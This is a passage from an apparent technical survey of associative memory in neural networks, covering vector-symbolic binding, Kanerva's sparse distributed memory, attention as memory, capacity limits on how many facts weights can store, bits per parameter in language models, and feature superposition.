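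In these schemes, a bound pair normally resembles neither of its parts, so comparing the trace directly with the vector for Paris does not show whether Paris is part of a stored pair. Sparse binary schemes are an exception because their bound vectors keep some of each part's active bits, which lets a direct search find the parts without unbinding.

As in a matrix memory, different sets of pairs can add up to nearly the same trace. Deng and Raviv (2025), in *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery*, avoid this by choosing the vectors from an error-correcting code instead of at random. Their algorithm is guaranteed to recover every bound item from a sum if the number of items and the amount of noise stay within certain limits. But it requires vectors designed this way, and a language model's vectors come from training.

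### How much one vector can hold

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, derived one formula for the accuracy of several of these schemes. Let a vector with $d$ components hold $M$ items, and let the clean-up memory choose each answer from $K$ candidates. Every candidate's score is a sum of many small random terms and so follows a bell curve. The right answer's curve lies above the others by a signal-to-noise ratio of $s = \sqrt{d/M}$, and the probability that it beats all $K-1$ competitors is

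$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-h^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[\Phi(h+s)\big]^{K-1}\,dh$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The formula matched their simulations closely. From it, they calculated that a vector can return nearly 0.4 bits per component when there are 27 candidates, and over 0.5 when there are many. Plate's older approximation gives only 0.11 bits for 27 candidates, because it underestimates how much a heavily loaded memory still returns. The maximum comes at a load where many individual answers are wrong. Training the vectors by gradient descent did not improve on random ones.

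Later work raised the figure by decoding the sum with more sophisticated methods than a nearest-item search. Kleyko and colleagues report 1.2 bits per component for one such method and 1.4 for another.

Capacity is easier to use in practice as a count of items. In *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), who wanted to encode traffic scenes for automated driving, added up random vectors and checked when the sum stopped being clearly similar to its members. By their stricter threshold, vectors with 256, 512 and 1,024 components could hold about 25, 50 and 100 items; a looser threshold doubled these numbers. The strict threshold is a cosine of $3/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of components. A sum of $M$ random vectors has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{M}$ with each of them, so the limit should be close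 to $d/9$ items.

These were plain sums without bound pairs, and even the strict counts do not guarantee correct answers. With 25 items in 256 components and 27 candidates, the formula from Frady and colleagues predicts about 86 per cent accuracy. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Ganesan, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary vectors were difficult to use with more than 10 bound pairs, but that unitary vectors allowed up to 100 times as many, with clear responses from 1,024 pairs in 256 components. This is hard to reconcile with the capacity theory, which predicts that the noise in a single query at that load is twice the signal.

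A vector with 4,096 components could hold about 450 items by the $d/9$ rule. This might be enough for the facts relevant to one passage of text, but not for everything a language model has learned, most of which must be in the weights.

### Do language models bind?

A language model could bind vectors by convolution. Plate points out that convolution with a fixed vector is the same as multiplication by a certain matrix, so a layer of an ordinary network could perform it. However, the clearest evidence of binding in trained models is for a simpler operation.

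Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. They found that the model marks the words that belong together with a shared tag, which they call a binding ID. The tag is a vector added to the ordinary representation of a name or a country:

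$$\text{name: } f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{country: } f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $k$ is the number of the pair, $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the name and the country, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the tags for that pair. The model answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country whose tag number matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many passages. They then swapped the tags on the two countries inside LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. The model's accuracy on the original pairings fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, as expected if the model now pairs Alice with Thailand. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping the tags on both the names and the countries restored the original answers, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.99. Using random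 vectors in place of the tag differences had almost no effect.

The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of the two families studied, LLaMA and Pythia, but the models solved one question-answering task differently.

Adding a tag is not binding in Plate's sense, because if the model added all four tagged words into a single vector, the sum would be the same whether Alice went with France or with Thailand. In Plate's similar example, "red circle" plus "blue triangle" equals "red triangle" plus "blue circle". The tags work in a transformer because each word has its own position, which keeps each sum of word and tag separate. These pairings come from the prompt and exist only in the activations. As Feng and Steinhardt note, recalling a fact learned in training depends on the weights instead, so their result does not show how a model stores the capital of France.

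Dhayalkar (2025), in *Attention as Binding*, draws a broader parallel between attention and vector-symbolic memory. For each position, attention compares a query vector $q$ with a key $k_j$ from each earlier position and returns a weighted sum of the values $v_j$ at those positions. Dhayalkar reads the keys as roles, the values as fillers and the weighting as a soft form of unbinding, with the residual stream holding the results in superposition. The analogy should hold best when the keys are nearly perpendicular and attention concentrates on a few positions. Deng and Raviv also describe attention as essentially an example of binding and superposition.

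Attention is closer to the matrix memory than to Plate's trace. If the attention weights were the dot products $q \cdot k_j$, the output would be $\sum_j v_j (k_j \cdot q)$, which is what a correlation matrix memory returns for the key $q$. Real attention sharpens these weights, and it keeps every key and value in a separate slot, so it does not have to recover anything from a compressed sum. Dhayalkar's paper is conceptual and proposes ways to measure how well a model fits the analogy, but that measurement is still to be done.

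Other researchers have used vector-symbolic codes to interpret models. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) describes a method that translates the residual stream into these codes, then uses their algebra to query which concepts are present. The method covers the whole residual stream, so the user does not have to choose a layer. Like any probe, it shows what information is present, but it does not show that the model itself binds and unbinds vectors to use that information.

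### Is a language model a hologram?

Benzon, in *Are (at least some) Large Language Models Holographic Memory Stores?*, suggests that the whole model is a hologram. The weights would be the plate, on which training has superimposed all the training texts. Benzon puts their number at 175 billion for the model behind ChatGPT. The prompt would be the reference beam, and the model would sweep its entire memory each time it produced a piece of output. Benzon calls the post "quick and dirty notes" and gives no formula for how the weights bind one text to another.

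Parts of the idea can still be tested. If the weights work like a holographic plate, deleting a random tenth of them should weaken all facts by similar amounts, and it should matter little which tenth is deleted. An experimenter could delete equal numbers of weights from different layers and compare how much each fact weakens. Large differences would be evidence against the whole network working as a single plate, although each layer might still work as a separate one.

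The comparison with a reference beam can also be tested. An optical hologram is linear, so two reference beams together produce the sum of two pictures. A transformer has nonlinear steps in every layer, so mixing the internal vectors of two prompts should not in general give a mixture of their two outputs, and the difference can be measured. The claim that the weights are a superposition of texts is harder to test, because no text has a fixed contribution to subtract. The model's use of its whole memory for every output is weak evidence of holographic storage, because any network that multiplies by all its weights does the same, including one that stores each fact in its own neuron.

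Plate's scheme gives a sharper test because it specifies the operation. In the record about France, the other two pairs together contribute twice as much variance to each component as the capital does. If their fillers are unknown, one component can carry at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, or about 0.3 bits, of information about the capital, whereas identifying one city out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. If a language model stores facts as a sum of bound pairs in one vector, any single component of that vector will reveal almost nothing about a given item, but unbinding the vector with the item's partner will recover it.

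## Sparse distributed memory

A *sparse distributed memory* writes each item in many places, but those places make up only a small fraction of the memory. Pentti Kanerva proposed this design in *Sparse distributed memory* (1988) as a model of human long-term memory. In a matrix or holographic memory, by contrast, nearly every number helps to store every item.

### Addresses, locations and counters

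Kanerva started from ordinary computer memory, where an address of perhaps 20 bits selects one storage location out of a million. He wanted addresses long enough to describe a scene or a moment of experience, for example 1,000 bits. No machine could have a location for each of the $2^{1000}$ possible addresses, so the memory has locations for only a sample of them, say a million *hard locations*. Each has a random 1,000-bit address that never changes. The memory is called "sparse" because these locations are thinly scattered among the possible addresses.

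An incoming address almost never matches a hard location exactly, so it activates every hard location within a certain *Hamming distance*, the number of bits in which two addresses differ. Two random 1,000-bit addresses differ in about 500 bits, with a standard deviation of 16. A radius of 451 bits is about three standard deviations below that average, so it includes roughly one location in a thousand, or about 1,000 of the million.

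Each location has a counter for every bit of the words it stores. To write a word, the memory adds 1 to each active location's counters where the word has a 1 and subtracts 1 where it has a 0. To read, it sums the counters of all active locations, bit by bit, and outputs a 1 wherever the sum is positive. Reading from the same address activates the same thousand locations, and each contributes a copy of the word. The other words stored in those locations mostly cancel out.

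Kanerva (1993), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, related this design to the correlation matrix memory, which it extends by one step. Let $y$ be a vector with a 1 for each active location and a 0 for every other, and write the words $v_i$ with $-1$ in place of 0. The counters $C$ and the sums that they return are then

$$C = \sum_i v_i\, y_i^\top, \qquad C\,y = \sum_i (y_i \cdot y)\, v_i$$

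The dot product $y_i \cdot y$ is the number of locations that both addresses activate. An editor can replace a word as in a matrix memory, by adding the new word minus the old one to the active locations. This changes the sums for any other address in proportion to its overlap with the edited address. But if the memory stored the old word five times, subtracting it once leaves four copies. Also, the counters in Kanerva's example stop at 15 and $-15$, so once a counter has hit its limit, subtraction no longer restores its earlier value.

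### A partial location

Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, recalculated the overlaps for a million locations and a radius of 451 bits, and found the figures in Kanerva's book slightly too low. By their count, an address activates 1,072 locations on average. The table gives the number of activated locations that two addresses share, and the cosine between the same two addresses if they were keys in an ordinary matrix memory.

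| Bits that differ | Cosine of the addresses | Shared locations | Share of an item's locations (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,072 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 477 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 286 | 27 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 103 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 32 | 3 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Two unrelated items share about one in a thousand of the locations they each use. Similar items share many, but the fraction they share is far smaller than their cosine. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum had a cosine of 0.6 in the two-fact matrix, so an edit to one passed on six tenths of the change to the other. In sparse distributed memory, an edit passes on only a tenth of the change at the same cosine.

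An item in this memory therefore has a partial location, a set of about 1,072 hard locations that contain all its copies. With 10,000 items stored, each of these locations also holds copies of about ten other items, but the ten differ from one location to the next, and an unrelated item seldom has copies in more than a few of them. Erasing the whole set would destroy the item and remove about 0.1 per cent of an unrelated item's copies, but an item 100 bits away would lose 27 per cent. In a matrix memory with dense keys, erasing every weight that an item uses would erase every stored item.

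Erasing some of the locations that store an item weakens recall gradually. Kanerva's 1993 approximation of the noise suggests that, with 10,000 items stored and an exact address, the memory would return practically every bit correctly after losing a random half of the item's locations. After losing 90 per cent, it would get one or two of the 1,000 bits wrong, and after losing 99 per cent, about 160. An experimenter who removed each location on its own would find none that noticeably affected recall, even though the item is stored in only a thousandth of the memory.

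### Repeated reading and the critical distance

If each word serves as its own address, the memory can use its output as the next address and read again. Kanerva (1989), in *A Cerebellar-Model Associative Memory as a Generalized Random-Access Memory*, drew a circle on a 16-by-16 grid, made nine noisy versions by changing 20 per cent of the bits at random, and stored them. Given a tenth noisy version, the memory returned a fairly clean circle, and a second reading returned a nearly perfect one. The clean circle itself was never stored, so an editor could not delete it by subtracting a single write.

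Repeated reading works only if the first address is close enough to the stored item. Brogliato, Chada and Linhares (2014), in *Sparse distributed memory*, go through an example from Kanerva's book in which 10,000 random items are stored. According to the book, an address 200 bits from an item shares about 97 locations with it. Reading there gets 83 per cent of the bits right, so the output is about 170 bits from the item, and the next reading starts closer. Beyond the *critical distance*, readings drift away from the item. Kanerva put this distance at 209 bits, only slightly more than the 200 in the example.

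An item can be intact in the counters even when a given cue fails to retrieve it. Brogliato and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. In their simulations, storing an item twice instead of once greatly increased its critical distance, and more repetitions increased it further. By analogy, a fact that appears often in training should be easier to reach through unusual wordings.

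The critical distance shrinks as the memory fills up. Denning (1986), in *A View of Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory*, reports that this distance is about half the activation radius until the number of stored words reaches a hundredth of the number of locations, and falls to zero at a tenth. Kanerva's 1993 analysis likewise gives a capacity of 96,000 words for a million locations, if 99.9 per cent of bits must be right and the addresses are exact. The practical advice is to store only 1 to 5 per cent as many words as the memory has locations.

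In the simulations by Brogliato and colleagues, however, the critical distance was already very small after 40,000 items, which they suspect is because some locations fill up sooner than others. The radius probably matters too. Kanerva's formula gives a capacity of 96,000 words only with a smaller radius, at which each address activates about 170 locations. With 1,072 active locations, it gives about 48,000. The capacity is lower because unrelated items more often share several locations with the cue, and each item's copies in those locations all shift the sum in the same direction.

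The advantage of sparse addressing is that one can add locations without making the words longer. A million locations for 1,000-bit words need a billion counters, while a matrix memory for the same words has a million weights. Sparse addressing does not make the individual counters more efficient. In *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM*, Keeler calculated that the information stored is proportional to the number of connections, with the same constant for Kanerva's memory and for Hopfield networks, which are close relatives of the correlation matrix memory.

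### Attention as a way of reading this memory

Bricken and Pehlevan used the overlap counts to connect this memory to attention in transformers. Attention sharpens its weights with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates the dot product of each key $k_j$ with the query $q$ and divides by the total. The output is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\, k_j \cdot q}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, k_j \cdot q}}$$

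where $\beta$ sets how strongly the best matches dominate. The derivation begins by describing a reading from Kanerva's memory as a sum over stored items, each weighted by the number of locations it shares with the query. This number falls roughly exponentially as the distance grows. The fit is only approximate: in the table, going from 100 to 200 bits leaves 36 per cent of the overlap, and going from 300 to 400 leaves 24 per cent, whereas a true exponential would leave the same share each time. Next, for addresses of $n$ bits, the Hamming distance is $\tfrac{n}{2}(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two addresses as vectors. An exponential in the distance is therefore also an exponential in the cosine, $e^{\beta\cos\theta}$ times a constant. Dividing by the sum of all the weights cancels the constant and leaves the softmax formula.

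This holds only if queries and keys have length 1, so that their dot product is a cosine, and $\beta$ fits the activation radius. A larger $\beta$ corresponds to a smaller radius. The hard locations must also cover the relevant addresses well enough for the number of shared locations to reflect distance.

Standard transformers meet the first condition only loosely, because they rescale vectors before attention but do not fix the lengths of queries and keys. A variant called query-key normalisation fixes these lengths and learns $\beta$ in training. In such models trained on five translation tasks, $\beta$ was between 10 and 25, among the values that Bricken and Pehlevan had calculated as best for different purposes, such as tolerating noisy cues. For two sizes of GPT-2, they had to infer $\beta$ from the largest scores on eight texts. Most values were between 3 and 12, which they regard as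 lower bounds.

This is weak evidence that trained attention works as a sparse distributed memory. The calculated optima assume random patterns, and Bricken and Pehlevan call them a weak reference for trained models. Almost any attention that favours some positions without ignoring all the others would correspond to some radius. The result also concerns only how attention weighs items when reading. Attention stores each key and value separately, so changing one value does not alter the others, whereas in Kanerva's counters it would.

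The MLP block is a closer match for storage. Kanerva's 1993 chapter described the memory as a network with one hidden layer. The hard addresses are the weights into the hidden units, and the counters are the weights out of them. In a transformer, these would be the up-projection and the down-projection. But far more units are active in a transformer. Geva and colleagues found that 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active. If two unrelated inputs each activated a random tenth of the neurons, they would share a tenth of their active neurons, about a hundred times the share in Kanerva's example.

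### An MLP designed to forget less

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, made an MLP about as sparse as Kanerva's memory to try to reduce *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of networks to lose earlier skills when they learn new ones. In their version, only the $k$ most strongly activated hidden neurons respond to an input. They also scaled the inputs and each neuron's weights to length 1, allowed no negative weights, and removed the bias terms, constants that raise or lower a neuron's activation regardless of the input. The neurons' addresses could change in training, unlike Kanerva's hard addresses, which they considered unable to model real data well.

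The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Another network first converted the images to vectors. The networks being tested learned two classes at a time, with 2,000 passes through each pair, and then had to tell all ten classes apart. All the networks below had 10,000 hidden neurons, and in the sparse MLP only 10 were active at a time.

| Method | Final accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
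| Ordinary MLP | 21 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65 |
| Sparse MLP | 71 |
| FlyModel | 82 |
| Sparse MLP with elastic weight consolidation | 86 |
| Ordinary training on all classes at once | 93 |

The ordinary MLP's 21 per cent is about what a network would score if it remembered only the last two classes. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. FlyModel, an earlier design based on the fruit fly's brain, keeps its addresses fixed, as Kanerva's memory does. It did better than the sparse MLP alone.

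Forgetting decreased as $k$ became smaller, but limiting the number of active neurons was not enough to prevent it. In a smaller network with 1,000 neurons, accuracy fell from 63 to 20 per cent when Bricken and colleagues stopped fixing the vectors' lengths or restored the hidden neurons' bias terms. The same few neurons then became active for every input, and each new task overwrote their weights. Sparse activity protects old items only if different items activate different neurons. The method also needed fixed input vectors. When the layers that produced those vectors trained at the same time, many neurons stopped responding to any input and the network forgot again.

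Two later papers return to the design's fixed random projections for choosing the active units. In *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026), only the stored values change during learning. Its successor, *Episodic looking* (2026), uses the projection to switch off most of a hidden layer.

Other researchers have tried sparse designs on language. Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026), in *The Art of Not Forgetting*, report that their sparse system forgot less than a transformer of equal size trained with elastic weight consolidation. Their system also used a different learning rule and a separate memory, so sparseness may not account for all of the improvement. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compared a new sparse language model with a mixture-of-experts transformer, which is already sparse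 because it sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. The new model learned specialised subjects about as well and forgot less of its original training data.

These experiments measure how much a network forgets while learning whole tasks or subjects, which is a cruder test than changing one fact. The editing method MEMOIR and sparse memory layers apply the same principle to changing single facts. The theory predicts that when a fact activates a smaller and more distinctive set of units, an experimenter can localise it more precisely and an edit to those units will disturb other facts less.

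## How many facts a set of weights can hold

How many associations a matrix can hold depends on what counts as recall. If the memory has to return each value with almost no crosstalk from the others, it can hold little more than one association per dimension of the keys. If the right value only has to score higher than every other candidate, as when a language model picks its next word, the same matrix can hold dozens of times as many.

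### A nearly clean readout

Suppose that the values have length 1 and are unrelated to one another, and that the crosstalk may have a mean squared length of at most $\varepsilon^2$. Abdulla and colleagues proved that a correlation matrix memory whose keys have $d$ components can then hold no more than

$$n \le d\,(1 + \varepsilon^2)$$

associations. The proof works out how much $n$ keys must overlap. Put the dot products of all pairs of keys in an $n \times n$ table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $d$ of them differ from zero, because the keys have only $d$ components. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $d$ are equal, and it is then $n^2/d$. This sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by $n$ leaves the average crosstalk energy per key, which therefore can't be less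 than $n/d - 1$.

If the crosstalk can be up to half as long as the value ($\varepsilon = 0.5$), no method of computing keys can store more than 1,280 associations at a width of 1,024, or 5,120 at a width of 4,096. By the same standard, a memory of width 1,024 holds only 257 associations with random keys and 58 with keys grouped into topics. Centring the grouped keys raises the 58 to 101.

A memory that fails this standard badly can still retrieve the right value. When a memory of width 1,024 stored 4,096 associations under grouped keys, the crosstalk was about four times as long as the value, but the right value still scored highest for 99.5 per cent of the keys.

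### The highest score

When only the highest score matters, the limit depends on the strongest of many weak competitors. Suppose that all keys and values are random and that each of the $n$ keys has its own value. The right value scores about 1. A wrong value's score is a sum of about $n$ terms, each the product of a cosine between two keys and a cosine between two values. Both cosines are typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each term is about $1/d$. The signs are random, so the sum is typically about $\sqrt{n}/d$. This is small, but there are $n-1$ wrong values, and the largest of $n$ draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The right value therefore wins if

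$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{d}\,\sqrt{2 \ln n} < 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad d^2 > 2\,n \ln n.$$

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that the exact threshold for large matrices is $d^2 = 2n \ln n$. A matrix that gets every answer right almost certainly exists if $d^2$ exceeds $2n \ln n$ by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly does not if $d^2$ falls short by any fixed percentage. The threshold is about 48,600 associations at a width of 1,024 and 628,000 at a width of 4,096.

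A plain sum of outer products does not reach this limit. It needs $d^2$ to be at least $8n \ln n$, because the argument above describes only a typical key. In a plain sum, crosstalk also shifts the right value's own score, and among tens of thousands of keys, a few will combine a low score for the right value with a strong competitor. The memory in Barnfield and colleagues' proof reaches full capacity by correcting these few keys, in effect through a round of edits. It stores all associations as a plain sum in most of the coordinates, then adds an outer product for each weak key in a small block of coordinates reserved for corrections.

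The proof that no matrix can do better expresses each requirement as a matrix, which is the difference between the right value and a wrong one, multiplied by the key. A memory gives the right answers only if its dot product with every such matrix is positive. Past the threshold, these matrices can be multiplied by positive numbers so that they sum to zero. The memory's dot product with that sum would then have to be both positive and zero, which is impossible.

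A looser standard raises the capacity again. In a network with many layers, one layer may only need to rank the right answer near the top, with later layers selecting it. Barnfield and colleagues also calculated the limit when the right value only has to outscore the average of its strongest competitors. If those competitors are the top 1 per cent, the formula gives a capacity of about $0.12\,d^2$ associations, with almost all keys meeting the standard.

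| Standard of recall | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared crosstalk at most 0.25, best possible keys | 1,280 | 5,120 |
| Right value scores highest, plain sum | 13,800 | 174,000 |
| Right value scores highest, best matrix | 48,600 | 628,000 |
| Right value beats the average of the top 1 per cent, best matrix | 129,000 | 2,070,000 |

Every row except the first is asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact only as the width grows without limit. The convergence is slow, and in simulations at moderate widths, memories held more than the threshold allows. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that $d^2 = n(2 \ln n - 3 \ln\ln n)$ is a better approximation, which would raise the 48,600 to roughly 70,000.

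The larger figures also assume random, independent vectors. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) points out that the threshold stays the same if the keys only favour some directions over others, because the best matrix can undo this by whitening the keys. But real facts come in clusters, and Abdulla and colleagues warn that capacities calculated for independent keys do not carry over to correlated ones.

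Facts also often share an answer, as when many landmarks are in Paris. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a single matrix may then be as low as $d$. If there are only two possible answers, for example, the choice depends only on the difference between their scores, which is the dot product of the key with one vector of $d$ numbers. The matrix's $d^2$ weights affect the choice only through that vector.

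### Why the best matrix has thin margins

Giorlandino and colleagues derived the same threshold using methods from statistical physics. They simplified the problem by giving each key its own set of competing values. A random matrix then gets any one answer right with probability $1/n$, and all $n$ with probability $n^{-n} = e^{-n \ln n}$. Since the matrix has $d^2$ adjustable numbers, they expected the limit to come where $n \ln n$ is some fixed multiple of $d^2$, and the full calculation showed that this multiple is one half.

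Their analysis also explains how the best matrix stores more facts than the plain sum. In the plain sum, the scores of the right values vary widely, so some facts have much more margin than they need while others fail. The best matrix fits in more facts by giving nearly all the right values about the same score, just above that of the strongest competitor.

As the number of stored facts grows, fewer matrices get all the answers right. Near capacity, any two that do are almost parallel, so a smaller change to the weights can flip an answer the editor didn't mean to change.

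### From one matrix to an MLP

Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP with $m$ hidden neurons and inputs and outputs of width $d$ can store nearly $md$ associations, short only by logarithmic factors. Such an MLP has $2md$ weights, so its capacity grows almost in proportion to its number of parameters. The MLPs and single matrices they trained scaled the same way. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either the attention weights or the MLP, if the one it uses is large enough. Capacity alone therefore gives no reason to expect facts only in MLP blocks. If many facts share an answer, the MLP in their construction needs roughly as many hidden neurons as there are facts with the most common answer.

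There is a limit to how efficient any such memory can be. Picking one of $V$ possible answers takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so $F$ facts take $F \log_2 V$ bits. If each weight can hold only a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion. The MLP that Garcia and colleagues built to approximate the squared cosine reaches this optimal rate. Each of its hidden neurons multiplies two random projections of the input, and the down-projection is a plain sum of outer products of values and hidden responses. With random keys and values, its smallest decoding margin is

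$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\,\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}}$$

Here $F$ is the number of facts, $m$ the number of hidden neurons, $d$ the width of the input and output vectors, and $C$ a constant. The 1 is approximately the margin without crosstalk. The other term bounds the crosstalk, and the reasoning is much the same as for a single matrix. After the hidden layer, two unrelated keys typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and two unrelated values overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Adding up $F$ products of these overlaps, with random signs, gives about $\sqrt{F/(md)}$. The factor $\sqrt{\log F}$ covers the worst case among all facts and competitors. The formula closely fitted the margins that Garcia and colleagues measured, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97.

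The guaranteed margin reaches zero at a certain value of $F \log F/(md)$, here called full load. It is 0.5 at a quarter of full load, 0.29 at half, and 0.05 at nine tenths.

Clustered keys and values reduce the margin further, because three penalties multiply the crosstalk term. The first grows as keys crowd together after the hidden layer, as the keys for Paris landmarks might, and the second grows as values crowd together, as those for European capitals might. The third is largest when the facts a key wrongly activates are the ones whose values are hardest to distinguish from the correct value. The number of parameters needed grows with the square of these penalties, so doubling the penalty for crowded keys requires four times as many parameters to store the same facts. Garcia and colleagues reduce the crowding by whitening the keys.

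A transformer can make mistakes even when its MLP stores facts with a positive margin. Garcia and colleagues put fact-storing MLPs behind an attention layer that had to pick out the key from a sequence of meaningless tokens. The attention layer passed on a slightly inaccurate key, and more meaningless tokens made it less accurate. The transformer could therefore make mistakes even if its MLP got every answer right when given exact keys. It became reliable only once the MLP's smallest margin was well above zero.

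### Bits per parameter

Converting these limits into bits makes them easier to compare with real language models. Choosing one of $n$ values takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so a matrix at the threshold $d^2 = 2n \ln n$ holds about $d^2/(2 \ln 2)$ bits, or 0.72 bits per weight. A plain sum holds a quarter of that.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the capacity of transformers with up to half a billion parameters by training them on invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Together with a randomly chosen pronoun, these details come to 47.6 bits per person. They used the probabilities a model gave to the correct names and details to calculate how many of the bits it had learned.

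After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter regardless of depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. With 10 million people in the data, this comes to about 26 parameters per person. After only 100 exposures, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. Models without any MLP blocks stored as much as the others after 1,000 exposures, but more than a third less after 100. This fits the theorem that attention can also hold facts.

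These training texts contained little besides facts. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the drop to a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small transformers on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048, so each string contained 704 bits. They then increased the number of strings until the total amount memorised stopped rising. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage.

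The two figures measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and personal details, not what the models learned about the sentences around them. The models had seen these facts in many wordings and could use them to answer questions after further training. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model had learned about fixed strings, which it only had to continue in their original order. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two figures as estimates of one quantity, between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, but a model can store more of one kind of information than of another.

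Both studies also count partial knowledge. If a model raises the probability of the right birth city from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2, it has 6.6 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the city, but another city may be almost as probable. A model can therefore store most of the bits of a fact and still have almost no decoding margin.

Newer estimates also vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for random labels in another family of transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits per parameter for a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The measurements support the theory's claim that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the bits stored per parameter depend on the task and the training.

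### Compact storage or separable facts

If all keys were perpendicular, editing one fact would not affect any other, but a matrix of width 1,024 has room for only 1,024 such keys, or one fact for every 1,024 weights. At the threshold for random keys, it holds one fact for every 22 weights. This higher density requires the keys to overlap, which makes the crosstalk in a readout about seven times as long as the right value. The memory still works because only a small part of this crosstalk lies along any one competing value. An editor who wants to change one fact without shifting any other readout has to give up most of this capacity.

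The load also determines how accurate a key has to be. Suppose a reworded question produces a key whose cosine with the stored key is $c$. The right value's score drops to about $c$, while the competitors' scores stay as high as before. By the same argument that gave the threshold, a typical fact is still recalled if $c$ is greater than $\sqrt{2n \ln n}/d$. When $n \ln n$ is at half its limit, a cosine of 0.71 is enough, but at nine tenths of the limit the cosine has to be about 0.95. So fewer wordings retrieve a stored fact as the memory fills up, as in sparse distributed memory.

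Rounding also disturbs the weights. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding 16-bit weights to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, even in models that held 2 bits per parameter. Rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. So even densely packed facts could tolerate a small error in every weight, but not a large one. *Linger and Lose* (2026) repeated the biography experiment with models trained at five levels of precision on more facts than they could hold. At low precision, some models' knowledge collapsed, and their measured capacity fluctuated between low and partial levels. A low tolerance for error could explain these losses, but so could the smaller number of bits in each weight. A better test would apply the same rounding to two models that hold the same facts, one nearly full and one with room to spare.

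A single edit disturbs stored facts less than coarse rounding does, because with random keys the new value is rarely another fact's strongest competitor. Thin margins should matter more when the edited fact has close neighbours or when an editor makes many changes to the same weights.

Adding weights without adding facts should make all of these problems less severe. In the formula from Garcia and colleagues, doubling the hidden layer of an MLP at nine tenths of its full load raises the guaranteed margin from 0.05 to 0.33. But larger language models may also have more to store, so size alone does not show how full a model is. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 32 gigabytes of weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which studies how small models lose the meanings of rare words after heavy rounding, also cautions against claiming in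 general that larger models are more robust. A fair comparison would require training models of different sizes on the same facts and then making the same edits to each. The theory predicts that the larger models will be easier to edit, because facts packed near capacity have thin margins and flip under small disturbances.

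## Finding features that share the same neurons

Features can share the neurons of a layer, just as facts can share the weights of a matrix. A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular. This is called *superposition in activations*. In superposition in weights, many associations add up in one matrix and each can add crosstalk to every readout, whereas in an activation vector only the features active on the current input interfere with one another. For example, a feature for frogs can overlap with one for the Eiffel Tower without causing interference when a text about the Eiffel Tower doesn't activate the frog feature.

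Superposition can occur in weights without occurring in activations, and vice versa. A matrix with perpendicular keys still superposes associations in its weights. Attention keeps each value in its own slot, but the vector in a slot may still contain overlapping features. In an MLP block the two kinds are connected because the keys of the down-projection are activations, so if two features overlap there, the keys that contain them overlap too.

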